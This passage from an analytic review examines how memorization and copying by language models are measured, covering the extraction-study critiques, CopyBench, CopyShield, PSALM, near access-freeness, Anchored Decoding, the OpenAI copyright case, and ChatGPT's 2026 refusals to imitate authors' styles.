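Cooper first objects that five words are too few, and the way the measure adds up matches makes this worse. If a phrase such as "two cups on the table" occurs once in one output, every place where it appears in the book counts as covered. The released code also splits words at punctuation, so "don't" counts as two of the five words. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the study reported coverage of 20 to 51 per cent even though no single output shared a run of more than 20 words with the excerpt it was based on.

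His second objection is that the summaries leak wording, which the trimming step removes only if five words appear in a row. If the earlier prompt about the delayed ferry had been one of the summaries, the program would have removed nothing from "told the boy that the sea" and counted the match as memorization. The released code for GPT-4o also included an instruction to use every sentence of the summary in order, which he did not find in the code for the other two models.

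The third objection is the lack of a negative control, in which newly published books would go through the whole procedure, including the summaries. Cooper accepts that with such a control, researchers could in principle pool short matches into a valid measure.

#### What the synthetic stories show

In one of their other controls, the researchers fine-tuned the models on machine-written stories instead of real novels and tested them on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

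| Version of GPT-4o | Coverage | Longest run in one output |
|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 6.3% | 18 words |
| Fine-tuned on synthetic stories | 19.4% | 18 words |
| Fine-tuned on Murakami's novels | 72.3% | 425 words |

The study described the result for synthetic stories as near-zero extraction. Cooper rightly objects that 19.4 per cent cannot be close to zero in a control if the same number would count as a fifth of a memorized book in the main experiment. Fine-tuning on synthetic stories tripled the coverage without lengthening the longest run, so much of that 19.4 per cent probably consists of fragments that a capable writer could produce from the summary.

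The same table also supports the researchers. All three versions worked from summaries of the same book, so leaked wording cannot by itself explain why coverage rose from 19 to 72 per cent, and it certainly cannot explain a run of 425 words. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, gave results similar to fine-tuning on Murakami. The researchers argue that real novels, which were probably in the models' earlier training data, reactivate what the models memorized then.

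Cooper suggests another explanation for part of the increase. Training on literary prose may make a model better at turning a detailed summary into the kind of wording novels use, which would raise the number of short matches without any memorization.

#### New figures on chance and length

The current version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* estimates how much coverage arises by chance. The researchers paired each of 30 test books with three unrelated books. Coverage between unrelated books averaged 0.9 per cent, but coverage between a book and the outputs that fine-tuned models had written for an unrelated book averaged 11.1 per cent. The second figure is almost a third of the 35.2 per cent average for books by the fine-tuning author and almost a quarter of the 48.5 per cent average for books by other authors.

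This estimate supports Cooper's suggestion about literary prose. GPT-4o without fine-tuning averaged only 7.4 per cent when it worked from summaries of the book being tested. The fine-tuned models scored higher than that on books their prompts did not describe. The comparison is loose because the books and models differ, but it suggests that fine-tuning makes a model's prose share more stock phrases with any novel.

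The estimate does not measure how much coverage comes from leaked summaries, because the outputs came from summaries of a different book. The true background level for the main experiments is therefore probably above 11 per cent, by an unknown amount. A test on novels published after the models' training would measure chance matches and the effect of leaked summaries together, which neither of the study's chance controls does.

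Cooper also complained that the study did not report how long its matches were. The current version does. For books by authors other than the one used in fine-tuning, 76.6 per cent of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and 5.6 per cent were in runs of 50 words or more. For books by the same author, the figures were 89.8 and 1.7 per cent. The researchers cite the 5.6 per cent as evidence that the coverage does not come from short generic matches. But most of the coverage consists of the shortest runs the measure accepts, which supports the opposite conclusion. Counting only runs of 50 words or more would reduce the average coverage from 48.5 per cent of a book to roughly 2.7 per cent for books by other authors, and from 35.2 to roughly 0.6 per cent for books by the same author.

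The averages hide a few books that the models reproduced at length. These five combinations had the largest share of their coverage in long runs:

| Book | Model | Covered by runs of 5 or more words | Covered by runs of 50 or more words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | GPT-4o | 91.9% | 68.9% |
| *The Hunger Games* | GPT-4o | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| *Twilight* | GPT-4o | 85.9% | 43.6% |
| *Sapiens* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 41.6% |
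| *Sapiens* | GPT-4o | 68.1% | 24.1% |

A minimum of 50 words is stricter than the usual 37, so the claim that these models memorized large parts of these books still holds despite Cooper's objection to short matches. But the objection does undermine the 85 to 90 per cent figure, since even *Coraline*, a short and very popular children's novel, falls to 69 per cent, and *Twilight* falls by about half.

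The stricter figures probably understate the copying somewhat because they count only exact matches. A 90-word passage with one changed word in the middle is treated as two runs of under 50 words and is excluded. Joining neighbouring matches, as Ahmed and colleagues did, would show how many of the shorter runs belong to longer near-verbatim passages.

#### Long passages

Both sides agree that the long passages are real. The longest in a single output is about 460 words, and Cooper considers it effectively impossible for a model to assemble a passage even half that long from a summary. The study also found runs whose wording the summary could not have supplied, because they came from a different part of the book from the one it described. These made up 39.9 per cent of GPT-4o's runs of more than 20 words, 21.1 per cent of Gemini's and 14.3 per cent of DeepSeek's.

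The agreement between the three models is less informative. Their coverage scores for the same books correlated at 0.90 or higher, and the researchers take this as a sign that the companies trained on much the same texts. That may be so, but all three models also worked from the same summaries. Any of a book's wording left in its summary would raise all three models' scores on that book, and so would prose that is easy to predict.

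Long passages can show that a text was in the training data without showing which copy the model learned from. The researchers searched for the longest runs from each book in two collections of web pages totalling more than 8 trillion tokens. About 61 per cent of the runs, and about 90 per cent of those longer than 150 words, had no exact match. Since 80 of the 81 books are in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirated collection, the researchers consider complete pirated copies the likely source. But many runs failed to match only because of details such as the shape of a quotation mark. When the researchers ignored capital letters and punctuation, only about 13 per cent of the runs longer than 150 words were missing from the web collections. Most of the long passages could therefore have come from ordinary websites that quote or host the books.

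## Copying without shared wording, and how to test for derivation

A shared passage of several hundred words leaves little doubt that a model copied from a book, even if nobody knows which copy it learned from. If the model retells the book in new words, researchers have to look for shared events, characters or style instead. These are weaker evidence of copying, because two writers who have never read each other can have much of all three in common.

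### Counting events and characters

To measure reused plots and characters, Chen and colleagues compared generated stories with lists of about twenty events and the characters' names from each of 118 copyrighted novels. They gave the model under test the opening of a story based on one of the events and asked it to write an original story. The story counted as copying events if the checking model, Flan-T5-XL, found more than five from the list, and as copying characters if the story named more than three of the novel's characters who were not in the prompt. In a separate test of wording, the model continued a 200-word extract, and the continuation counted as copying if its ROUGE-L score against the next 50 words of the book was above 0.8.

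The table shows the percentage of outputs that failed each test.

| Model (2024) | Wording | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5 | 6.9 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3 70B with a filter against copied word sequences | 0.6 | 7.2 | 15.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

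The filter rejects any word that would complete a sequence found in the books. It removed nearly all the copied wording but had no real effect on the copying of plots or characters, so a low overlap score is weak evidence that a model isn't retelling its sources. From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo, one of these two kinds of copying increased and the other decreased.

The event counts are less reliable than the wording scores. When people checked a sample, 68 per cent of the events that Flan-T5-XL had marked as present were correct, and it had found 87 per cent of the events that were present. Its overall accuracy was 89 per cent. These figures imply that in 1,000 judgements about 204 events were present and 796 absent, and that the model wrongly marked about 83 of the absent ones, or one in ten, as present. A story with no connection to the novel would then be wrongly credited with about two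 of the nineteen or so events, so the threshold has to be well above two.

If the mistakes were independent, about 1 per cent of unrelated stories would still pass the five-event threshold. The real rate of chance matches must have been lower for some models, since only 0.2 per cent of Llama 2 7B's stories were flagged for copying events. But stronger models write fuller stories, which give the checker more chances to detect an event that isn't there. Chen and colleagues did not include novels that could not have been in the models' training data, so we can't tell how much of GPT-4 Turbo's 3.4 per cent is due to chance.

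### A threshold for similar meaning

*CopyShield* does have a comparison with unrelated text. Its researchers trained two open models on five out-of-copyright novels, including *Dracula* and *Moby-Dick*, until the models had largely memorized them. They then asked questions about scenes in the books and measured how close each answer came in meaning to the relevant passage. To set the threshold, they compared 500 passages from these novels with 500 from five other works:

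threshold = mean similarity + 3.09 × standard deviation = 0.33 + 3.09 × 0.095 ≈ 0.62

Unrounded inputs give the published figure of 0.625. The multiplier is 3.09 because a value from a normal distribution is at least 3.09 standard deviations above the mean one time in a thousand.

The paper does not explain why the false match rate on those same passages was 0.4 per cent instead of 0.1. Similarity scores may not follow a normal distribution. If a few unrelated passages share a subject, such as a funeral or a storm at sea, high scores will be more common than the formula assumes. Chance could also explain the difference if the researchers compared only a few hundred pairs. With 500 pairs, 0.4 per cent is two false matches where the expected number is 0.5, and two or more would occur about one time in eleven. If they compared every passage with every other, 250,000 pairs in all, chance is not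 a serious explanation. In that case they could have dropped the normal distribution and set the threshold at the score that one in a thousand of those pairs exceeded.

The choice of unrelated passages matters more than the shape of the curve. The other five works were *Alice in Wonderland*, *Crime and Punishment*, *The Great Gatsby*, *Romeo and Juliet* and *Wuthering Heights*, which have little in common with *Dracula* or *Moby-Dick*. Suppose passages from two Gothic novels had an average similarity of 0.45 with the same standard deviation. The threshold of 0.625 would then be 1.84 standard deviations above the average, and about 3 per cent of pairs with no copying would exceed it, thirty times the intended rate.

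Matching the genre would still not be enough, because the questions supply much of the content. One asks for a description of Jonathan Harker's first encounter with Count Dracula at the castle. Any sensible answer will mention Harker, the Count and a castle, whether the writer memorized the chapter or once read a summary. The fairest comparison would be with answers to the same questions from a model that was not trained on the book.

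The threshold also misses much of what people notice. It flagged 10 of 200 answers (5 per cent) from the Llama model without any defence. Three annotators read 50 of that model's answers next to the source passages, and at least two flagged 48 per cent of them for reproducing distinctive content beyond a general summary. The annotators had no comparison answers from a model that had not been trained on the novels, so their figure may include some ordinary plot knowledge. But a gap this wide suggests that a threshold strict enough to exclude chance similarity between unrelated books also excludes most retellings.

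The value of 0.625 is specific to one embedding model, and the same procedure gave 0.740 with a second. The two models agreed on at least 90 per cent of verdicts, but agreement that high is easier to reach when nearly all the verdicts are "no match".

### A style score that rose because the text was the same

Scharrenberg and Sun based their PSALM framework on EU copyright law. In it, a language model grades similarity in scene sequence and world-building as well as style, voice, character and plot. Four more graders look for reasons the similarity might be acceptable, such as parody, quotation or reliance on stock elements. Each grader breaks its question into parts. The style grader, for example, considers vocabulary, sentence structure, rhythm, rhetoric, organization and tone, then picks one of five scores from 0 (clearly different) to 1 (identical or nearly so).

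They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on about 500 passages by eleven Dutch authors from before 1900, in modern Dutch and in English translation. Each passage was the answer to a request for such a scene. They then gave the model the same requests and compared its answers with the originals. These are the average scores for the passages that they later tried to make the model forget:

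| Measure | English, before | English, after | Dutch, before | Dutch, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared wording | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| Style and narrative voice | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Character, plot, scenes and world | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

The first row undercuts the researchers' conclusion that fine-tuning led the models to adopt style and narrative patterns, beyond verbatim memorization. The models were reciting the passages, and identical texts have the same style and plot, so a perfect style score in these conditions adds nothing to the finding that the words are the same.

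The researchers then ran what they consider a cleaner test, using an unlearning method that trains a model to avoid chosen texts. The model stopped producing exact copies of those texts, the two measures of partial overlap fell to 0.15–0.20, and the style scores fell to 0.25–0.35. Partial overlap was still at least double its level before fine-tuning, so some wording had survived, although the researchers interpret the remaining similarity as style that persists after the wording is gone.

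After unlearning, the English model still reproduced word for word 55 per cent of the passages it was supposed to keep, and its answers for all of these passages averaged 0.81 on ROUGE-L and 0.82 on writing style. If the exact copies scored 1, the other answers averaged about 0.58 on ROUGE-L and 0.60 on style, so style did not outlast wording in these passages either. Separating style from wording would require outputs with entirely new wording, such as a new scene in one author's manner, graded alongside scenes in the manner of another author from the same period.

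Scharrenberg and Sun tested each grader on five pairs of texts they had written to represent the five scores, and every grader gave the expected score at least 92 per cent of the time. They accept that this shows consistency but not whether a copyright lawyer would agree.

### Comparing with a model that never saw the work

Better graders cannot solve the underlying problem, since a score for resemblance does not show where the resemblance came from. A more direct approach is to ask what the model would have written without the work. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned that question into a definition called near access-freeness. It compares the model with a "clean" model whose training data did not include the work. The model is near access-free to within k bits if, for every prompt, every protected work and every possible output:

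log₂(probability under the model ÷ probability under the clean model) ≤ k

Because this holds for each output separately, it also holds for any group of outputs, such as all those that closely resemble a given page:

probability under the model ≤ 2ᵏ × probability under the clean model

Suppose the clean model has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ of writing a particular passage, which is roughly what it would have for 50 tokens if it gave each one a chance of one in four. With a bound of 20 bits, the actual model's probability can be at most about a million (2²⁰) times higher, or about 10⁻²⁴. Someone could repeat the prompt a billion times and have almost no chance of seeing the passage. With a bound of 100 bits, the multiplier is about 10³⁰, so the model could produce the passage every time. The bound protects a passage only if k is well below the number of bits needed to specify that passage.

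The definition also correctly handles text that came from the user. If the prompt contains a page of a novel and an instruction to repeat it, the clean model will repeat it too. The ratio is then close to 1, and the copying is attributed to the prompt.

A guarantee that makes verbatim copying of a page practically impossible can place no limit on retelling the novel's plot, since other writers might well arrive at the plot by themselves. Suppose that a clean model reused more than five of a novel's listed events in 0.2 per cent of its stories, the rate that Chen and colleagues found for Llama 2 7B, and that the actual model did so in 6.9 per cent. The second rate is about 35 times the first, a difference of about 5 bits, so a 20-bit bound would allow it. The bound would even allow the model to retell the novel every time, because 20 bits is a factor of about a million, and a million times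 0.2 per cent is far more than 1. Running the event test on both models would still be useful as a measurement, because it would give the chance rate that *CopyBench* lacks.

Training a separate clean model for every protected work would take far too much compute. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data into two halves and train one model on each, so for any work in only one half, the other half's model is clean. They then combine the models by giving each output the smaller of its two probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If the first model recites passage A half the time and the second recites passage B half the time, but they otherwise agree, the combined model never produces either passage. Every other output becomes twice as likely, an increase of one bit in log-probability.

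This works only if the other half contains no copy of the work. Popular novels badly violate this condition because reviews, fan sites and pirated copies repeat their best-known pages. Combining the models does not remove a passage that both have memorized. The researchers suggest grouping related documents before the split, or training the clean model only on text from before the work existed.

### Objections to near access-freeness

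Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a near access-free model can still reproduce its training data word for word, for example when the prompt contains only a work's ideas, which copyright does not protect. The rule for combining two models, which takes the smaller of their probabilities for each text and then rescales, shows how this could happen. Suppose that, given a description of the plot, the first model always recites a passage from the work, while the second gives that passage a probability of 10⁻³⁰. The first model gives every other text a probability of zero, so only the passage keeps a nonzero probability, and rescaling raises it from 10⁻³⁰ to 1. This does not violate the definition, because the bound for that prompt is about 100 bits, which is large enough to allow the model to output the passage with certainty.

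The other route uses many prompts, because the limit applies to each one separately. Cohen constructs a model that reveals k bits of its training data with every prompt. At 20 bits a prompt, a 100-bit passage would take five prompts. Both proofs rely on training methods designed to fail, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may protect well enough in many ordinary settings. The proofs show that the definition alone does not guarantee what its name suggests.

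Cohen's alternative judges a user's whole behaviour instead of single prompts. It compares the real model with a "clean room" in which the model never saw the work or anything derived from it. If a user would be very unlikely to produce a copy in the clean room, say one chance in a million, then the real model must keep that user's risk of producing one below a stated level, say one in a thousand. The guarantee doesn't cover a user who pastes in a novel, since the same behaviour would produce a copy in the clean room. Cohen proves that differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single item can affect the model, meets this standard if the developer has first removed duplicates of every protected work, which is hard to do for popular novels.

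Other critics, including Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023), doubt that a measure of influence suits copyright at all. In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, they argue that such measures are both too broad and too narrow. The law lets later authors use the facts and ideas in a book, and in some circumstances its protected expression too, while a privacy measure treats any influence as a leak. A correct one-sentence summary of a new novel shows why such measures are too broad. A model that never encountered the book may be almost incapable of producing the summary, so the ratio is enormous, but nothing is wrong with the sentence. A high ratio is good evidence of derivation but no evidence that the model took anything it shouldn't have.

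Cohen agrees that copyright is not a form of privacy but thinks that neither near access-freeness nor his own proposal implies that it is. In his view, the sharpest legal criticism comes from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, who point out that copying from one source is not excused by the fact that the copier would otherwise have copied from another. The clean model tests for cause, which is not always what matters legally.

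### Anchored Decoding

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, applied the idea without retraining the large model. They trained a clean model, TinyComma 1.8B, on 169.5 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text. As Llama 3.1 70B writes, their program compares the two models' probabilities for each next token and blends them, giving the clean model more weight whenever the difference exceeds a budget. Tokens to which the models assign similar probabilities use little of the budget, and the unused part carries over to later tokens. If a prompt looks memorized, such as the first line of a famous novel, the budget starts in deficit, so the clean model has more influence at the beginning, where most of the copying occurred.

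On passages from 16 copyrighted novels, the method closed at least 75 per cent of the gap in copying between Llama and the clean model. At that level of protection, 53 per cent of the claims in its generated biographies were correct, against 9 per cent for the clean model alone. The method slowed text generation by a factor of only about 1.1.

The guarantee is weaker than the one in the 10⁻²⁴ example because it limits the average difference between the models instead of the largest. An average limit of 20 bits would, by itself, allow a model to recite a 100-bit passage about one time in five and behave like the clean model otherwise. The token-by-token budget prevents that pattern, since a long recitation soon uses up the budget. The researchers also tried a version that limits the largest difference, which wrote more fluently for the same amount of copying but got more facts wrong. They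 state that neither the guarantee nor the results certify that an output is legally safe.

The same comparison can serve as a rough detector. Llama and the clean model disagreed more strongly on the copyrighted novels than on story prompts posted on Reddit after Llama's training ended. The Reddit prompts are a necessary negative control because the two models differ in much more than their access to novels. Llama has nearly forty times as many parameters, so it predicts most good prose better, including prose it has never seen.

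### Why outsiders can rarely run the test

A strict test would need a second model with the same design, training recipe and data, except for the work in question. Only the developer of a commercial model has its recipe and data, and even the developer would need to find and remove every quotation and pirated copy of the work. Researchers have done this with their own models, as in the *Hubble* experiments, which planted passages in the training data of some models but not others.

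The test also requires the probability of whole passages. Outsiders can calculate this for an open model, but commercial services usually return text with few or no probabilities. Counting copies among repeated outputs is a poor substitute, because no feasible number of attempts could confirm a bound as low as 10⁻²⁴. If 10,000 attempts produce no copy of a passage, for example, that only suggests its probability is probably below about 3 in 10,000.

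It is much easier to show that a model exceeds such a bound. If a passage that a clean model would write with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ appears once in 1,000 attempts, the model almost certainly exceeds a 20-bit limit, because under that limit the chance of seeing the passage even once would be about 10⁻²¹. An openly licensed model can supply a rough value for the clean probability, and that value could be wrong by many orders of magnitude without changing the conclusion. This argument needs a long run of distinctive words. For a retelling, the clean probability might be 0.2 per cent or 5 per cent, and the conclusion would depend on which. An outsider who suspects that a commercial model has retold a novel can at best give the same prompts to several models of similar ability that are unlikely to have been trained on the novel, and count how often they produce the same story.

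## Use in copyright, impersonation and provenance disputes

A count of how often several models retell a novel may be the best evidence an outsider can collect. Its value in court depends on what the parties must prove, and few researchers designed their measures with that in mind.

### What copyright protects

US copyright protects an author's expression but not ideas, methods or concepts, and courts treat a general writing style as free for anyone to use. In the ferry example, the passage about the baker has the invented novelist's style but none of the novel's sentences, characters or events. A style embedding might give a whole book in that style a high similarity score, but the score would not establish infringement.

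A copyright owner must prove that the defendant copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to the work's protected parts. Before comparing the works, courts filter out facts, ideas and stock elements that any writer in the genre would use. Haviv and colleagues explain that how much remains determines how broad the protection is. A news report consists mostly of facts, so its protection is "thin" and covers little beyond near-identical wording. A novel with developed characters and an original plot has "thick" protection, so even a thorough rewording can infringe. A ROUGE-L score of 0.3 could therefore be harmless for a retold news story and irrelevant to whether a retold novel infringes.

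Appeals courts test for substantial similarity in different ways. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe the two-part test of the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states. The extrinsic part is an objective comparison of elements such as plot, dialogue, mood, pace, characters and sequence of events. The intrinsic part is an ordinary reader's subjective response. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, also relies on lay people's reactions.

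| What the owner has to show | Measures that bear on it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant copied the work | Long near-verbatim matches; comparison with a model that never saw the work | Whether the copying was unlawful |
| The works are objectively similar (extrinsic) | Matched passages; lists of shared events and characters | Which shared elements copyright protects |
| An ordinary reader finds them similar (intrinsic) | None directly; experiments with readers come closest | What a jury would decide |

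Event lists are the closest match to the extrinsic test, but they give a stock event as much weight as an original one. *CopyBench* flags a story that shares more than five of a novel's twenty or so listed events. If a fantasy story shares eight, and a court excludes five as genre conventions (a feast, a betrayal, a journey north), the remaining three would be too few to flag it.

The Ninth Circuit leaves the intrinsic test to the jury and excludes expert analysis, so an embedding distance can't be used in that test even if it predicts readers' reactions well. The readers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues were more like a jury, but they chose which of two passages was truer to an author's style, whereas a jury has to decide whether an output takes protected expression.

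### Similar outputs in the New York case

The main American case on AI outputs that resemble copyrighted works, before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, combines about a dozen lawsuits by authors, newspapers and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the authors' claim about ChatGPT's outputs because the complaint did not include examples he could compare with the books, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025).

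In October 2025, Judge Stein refused to dismiss a copyright claim in the authors' class action against OpenAI. He held that a jury could find a ChatGPT summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, and outlines for possible sequels, substantially similar to the original. Publishers Weekly's *Authors' Class Action Lawsuit Against OpenAI Moves Forward* quotes him as writing that the summary conveyed "the overall tone and feel of the original work" by repeating its plot, characters and themes.

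The judge distinguished this summary from ChatGPT's summaries of *New York Times* articles, which he had considered in an earlier ruling. According to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025), those summaries took only unprotected elements such as facts, and they differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure. He therefore considered style in the comparison, although similar style alone would not have been enough.

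The Martin summary would probably have scored low on measures of shared wording. Comparing lists of events would have flagged it, but would also flag the plot section of any encyclopedia article about the book. The sequel outlines would score low even on events, since a sequel's events are new, and only a count of character names would connect them to the novel.

The ruling let the claim go ahead but did not decide whether the outputs were fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts decide fair use by weighing factors such as the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original. In September 2026 both sides asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. On 6 November Judge Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside parties. The motions were still pending a few days later, when Hendrix (2026) described the case in *Friends of the Court Flock to the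 OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

#### OpenAI's figure for copied text

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that at most 0.00007 per cent of ChatGPT conversations, or seven in ten million, reproduced text from the plaintiffs' books. The reproduced text was typically a few dozen words long, close to the 37 words that researchers usually require before claiming extraction. The brief's introduction does not give the search's minimum match length or error rate, and either could change the figure.

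The total also includes every conversation about recipes or computer code, so the figure is a poor guide to what happens when someone wants a page of a novel. It covers only reproduced text, so it would leave out a reworded summary like the one of *A Game of Thrones*. The search for evidence could miss paraphrases too. In a November 2025 letter to the court in the newspapers' case, OpenAI (2025) proposed to find relevant conversations partly by n-gram matching, which finds quotations much more reliably than paraphrases.

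The extraction experiments measured what a determined researcher could recover, so they do not conflict with OpenAI's figure. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, argues that courts should judge outputs under realistic conditions, which would make ordinary conversations more relevant than extraction. Sag, a law professor at Emory University, supports neither party, but he concludes that the purpose of the training strongly favours fair use. Two federal judges in California reached the same result on training with books in 2025.

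#### Style and the market for books

Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) covers 194 books and lists word choice, syntax and turns of phrase among the "protected elements" that it says OpenAI encoded in its models. Copyright can protect a particular passage, but a preference for certain words or constructions is a habit of style, so a high style score would give this argument little support.

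Style matters more to the authors' argument that models able to imitate their writing will flood the market with competing books. One of the California judges, in a case against Meta, also warned that generative models could badly undermine the market for the works used to train them. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who include the Columbia copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, designed their experiment with these lawsuits in mind. The Register's *AI does a better job of ripping off the style* reports their view that courts need to rethink their assumptions about training as fair use, because readers preferred the fine-tuned models' imitations to those by human writers.

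OpenAI replies that copyright does not protect authors against competition from new books that don't infringe. If the court agrees, evidence about the quality of imitations becomes much less important to the case. If the court disagrees, the experiment only partly helps the authors, because readers compared two imitations of up to 450 words and nobody measured whether such imitations reduce sales of an author's books.

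### Whether the model itself is a copy

Some claimants argue that a model that can reproduce a work contains a copy of it. If they are right, then unless a defence such as fair use applies, a developer infringes copyright by making the model, and so does anyone who downloads its weights, even if nobody ever prompts the model for the text.

European courts have disagreed on whether an AI model contains copies of protected works. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, and found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics that had also appeared in its outputs. The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The Munich ruling was still under appeal on 31 July 2026, according to the music site laut.de in *KI-Urteil* (2026). Lemley and Cooper write that US courts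 have not yet faced the question.

They expect American courts to find a copy in a model only if it is straightforward to extract the work, although they consider that rule unsatisfactory as policy. Lemley has represented the defendants in several of these cases, including the two California rulings, but had no clients in the area by July 2026. Under such a rule, the chance of getting a copy in repeated attempts would matter a great deal:

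chance of at least one copy in n attempts = 1 − (1 − chance of a copy in one attempt)ⁿ

Llama 1 13B had a 14 per cent chance of completing a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly, so ten attempts would produce it about 78 per cent of the time. If the chance were one in a million, ten attempts would almost certainly fail. No court has said where the legal threshold lies between these two probabilities, or how much of the book the user may supply.

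Haviv and colleagues reject the inference that a model contains a copy of a book because the book can be extracted from it. In their view, an encrypted file that nobody can decrypt contains all the information in a book but is arguably not a copy of it. They compare extraction to recovering a deleted file from a hard drive, which takes effort and prior knowledge, and point out that researchers extracted *The Great Gatsby* by prompting with parts of the novel. They think evaluators should examine the model's outputs instead.

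The objection that the prompt supplied the copied text is strong when the prompt contains a detailed summary or much of the original. It is much weaker for the experiment that recovered nearly a whole *Harry Potter* book from Llama 3.1 70B using only a short piece of it, because the prompt cannot have supplied the other 300 pages.

Prospective plaintiffs asked Cooper about citing the contested figures from *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. Cooper warns that a result about memorization does not show market substitution, where people use the copy instead of buying or licensing the original. Fine-tuning also produces a different model from the one the public uses. A passage of several hundred words from a fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence of what ordinary ChatGPT users can obtain, though it is good evidence of what the original model memorized.

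### ChatGPT's refusal to imitate authors

In July 2026 OpenAI changed ChatGPT so that it declines to write in a living author's exact style and instead offers a piece with some of the author's general qualities. Reports differ on whether the change also covers dead authors. The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026) describes an audit of five chatbots that the research outlet No Latency published on 15 July. In that audit, ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but still imitated dead ones. By 27 July, ChatGPT was also refusing requests from the technology site Ars Technica to imitate Charles Dickens and Ernest Hemingway.

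Engadget's *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* reports that ChatGPT told a tester it could not closely imitate Agatha Christie because her works were still in copyright. The Next Web infers that OpenAI's rule now depends on copyright status rather than on whether the author is dead, but ChatGPT also refused to imitate Dickens, who died in 1870. In *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author*, Keverenge (2026) found that ChatGPT refused to imitate Stephen King but would imitate Shakespeare and Marlowe. OpenAI's December 2025 model specification had no rule on imitating authors in text, so outsiders have to guess what the rule is.

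The first step in measuring compliance is counting refusals, and the audit ran too few tests for that. It collected 35 responses, about seven from each chatbot. A chatbot that wrote the imitation 35 per cent of the time would still refuse all seven requests about one time in twenty. Concluding with the same confidence that a chatbot writes the imitation less than 1 per cent of the time would take roughly 300 refusals in a row.

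A refusal also does not settle how close the replacement text is to the author. Users who asked for Stephen King got an offer of small-town dread, and Hajdari (2026), in *Copyright win*, suggests that describing an author's style without giving the name might still work. A fuller test would give ChatGPT the same plot in several ways:

- with the author's name;
- with a description of the author's style but no name;
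- with the plot alone, as a control.

Testers would then measure how close each story is to the author's genuine work and to work by other writers in the genre. If ChatGPT follows the rule, neither the name nor the description should bring the story much closer to the author's work than the plot alone does.

The test also needs a model that attempts the imitation. When Gupta and Ishihara instructed GPT-5.2 to imitate people, none of its reviews passed as the target reviewer's, so a low LUAR similarity could mean that a model failed to imitate the author, not that it refused. Google's Gemini could serve this purpose because it imitated authors on request without caveats in the July audit. If Gemini's imitations scored no closer to the author than its plot-only stories, the measure could not detect imitation, and ChatGPT's low scores would be uninformative.

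Expert readers should also compare the stories, in case the measure is responding to the stories' topic rather than their style. The testers would still have to choose the threshold themselves, because OpenAI has not defined "exact style".

### Expert evidence of impersonation

Courts dealt with imitated writing long before chatbots. Gupta and Ishihara mention the British cases of Danielle Jones and Jenny Nicholl, in which the perpetrators sent text messages in their victims' names and deliberately copied their habits. A linguist in such a case can list the features that the disputed messages share with each person's known writing, explain how common those features are, and report a likelihood ratio if there is suitable data. The court decides whether the defendant sent the messages.

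In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), a federal court in New Jersey allowed an FBI analyst to describe similarities between threatening letters and the defendant's known writing, but not to give an opinion on who wrote the letters.

US federal judges decide whether to admit expert evidence under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*. They may consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has passed peer review, its known or potential error rate, whether standards govern its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. A 2023 amendment made explicit that the party calling the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not meets the rule's requirements, including that the expert reliably applied the method to the facts of the case.

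Several measures now have published error rates, which helps them meet the *Daubert* standard for expert testimony, but the rates have to come from texts like the disputed ones. LUAR's AUC of 0.961 on 700-word Amazon reviews would not support an opinion about a dozen text messages. Under cross-examination, an expert who used LambdaG, unlike one who used LUAR, could also point to the phrases behind the score.

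In *R v T* (2010), an English case about shoe prints, the Court of Appeal criticized an expert for calculating a likelihood ratio from uncertain statistics. The same objection could apply to a likelihood ratio for the authorship of threatening letters if the analyst had calibrated it on film reviews.

The defence may also argue that somebody used a chatbot to imitate the defendant. Suppose that a score as high as the one in the case occurs in 30 per cent of pairs of texts by the same person, 0.3 per cent of pairs by different people and 6 per cent of chatbot imitations. The likelihood ratio is 100 if the alternative is another person writing normally, but only 5 if it is a chatbot imitation.

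The 6 per cent figure would also go out of date. Gupta and Ishihara recommend periodically testing models' ability to impersonate people because that ability is advancing rapidly. A laboratory that validated its method on forgeries generated by GPT-4o would not know its error rate for forgeries generated by GPT-5.5.

### Whether a person or a machine wrote a text

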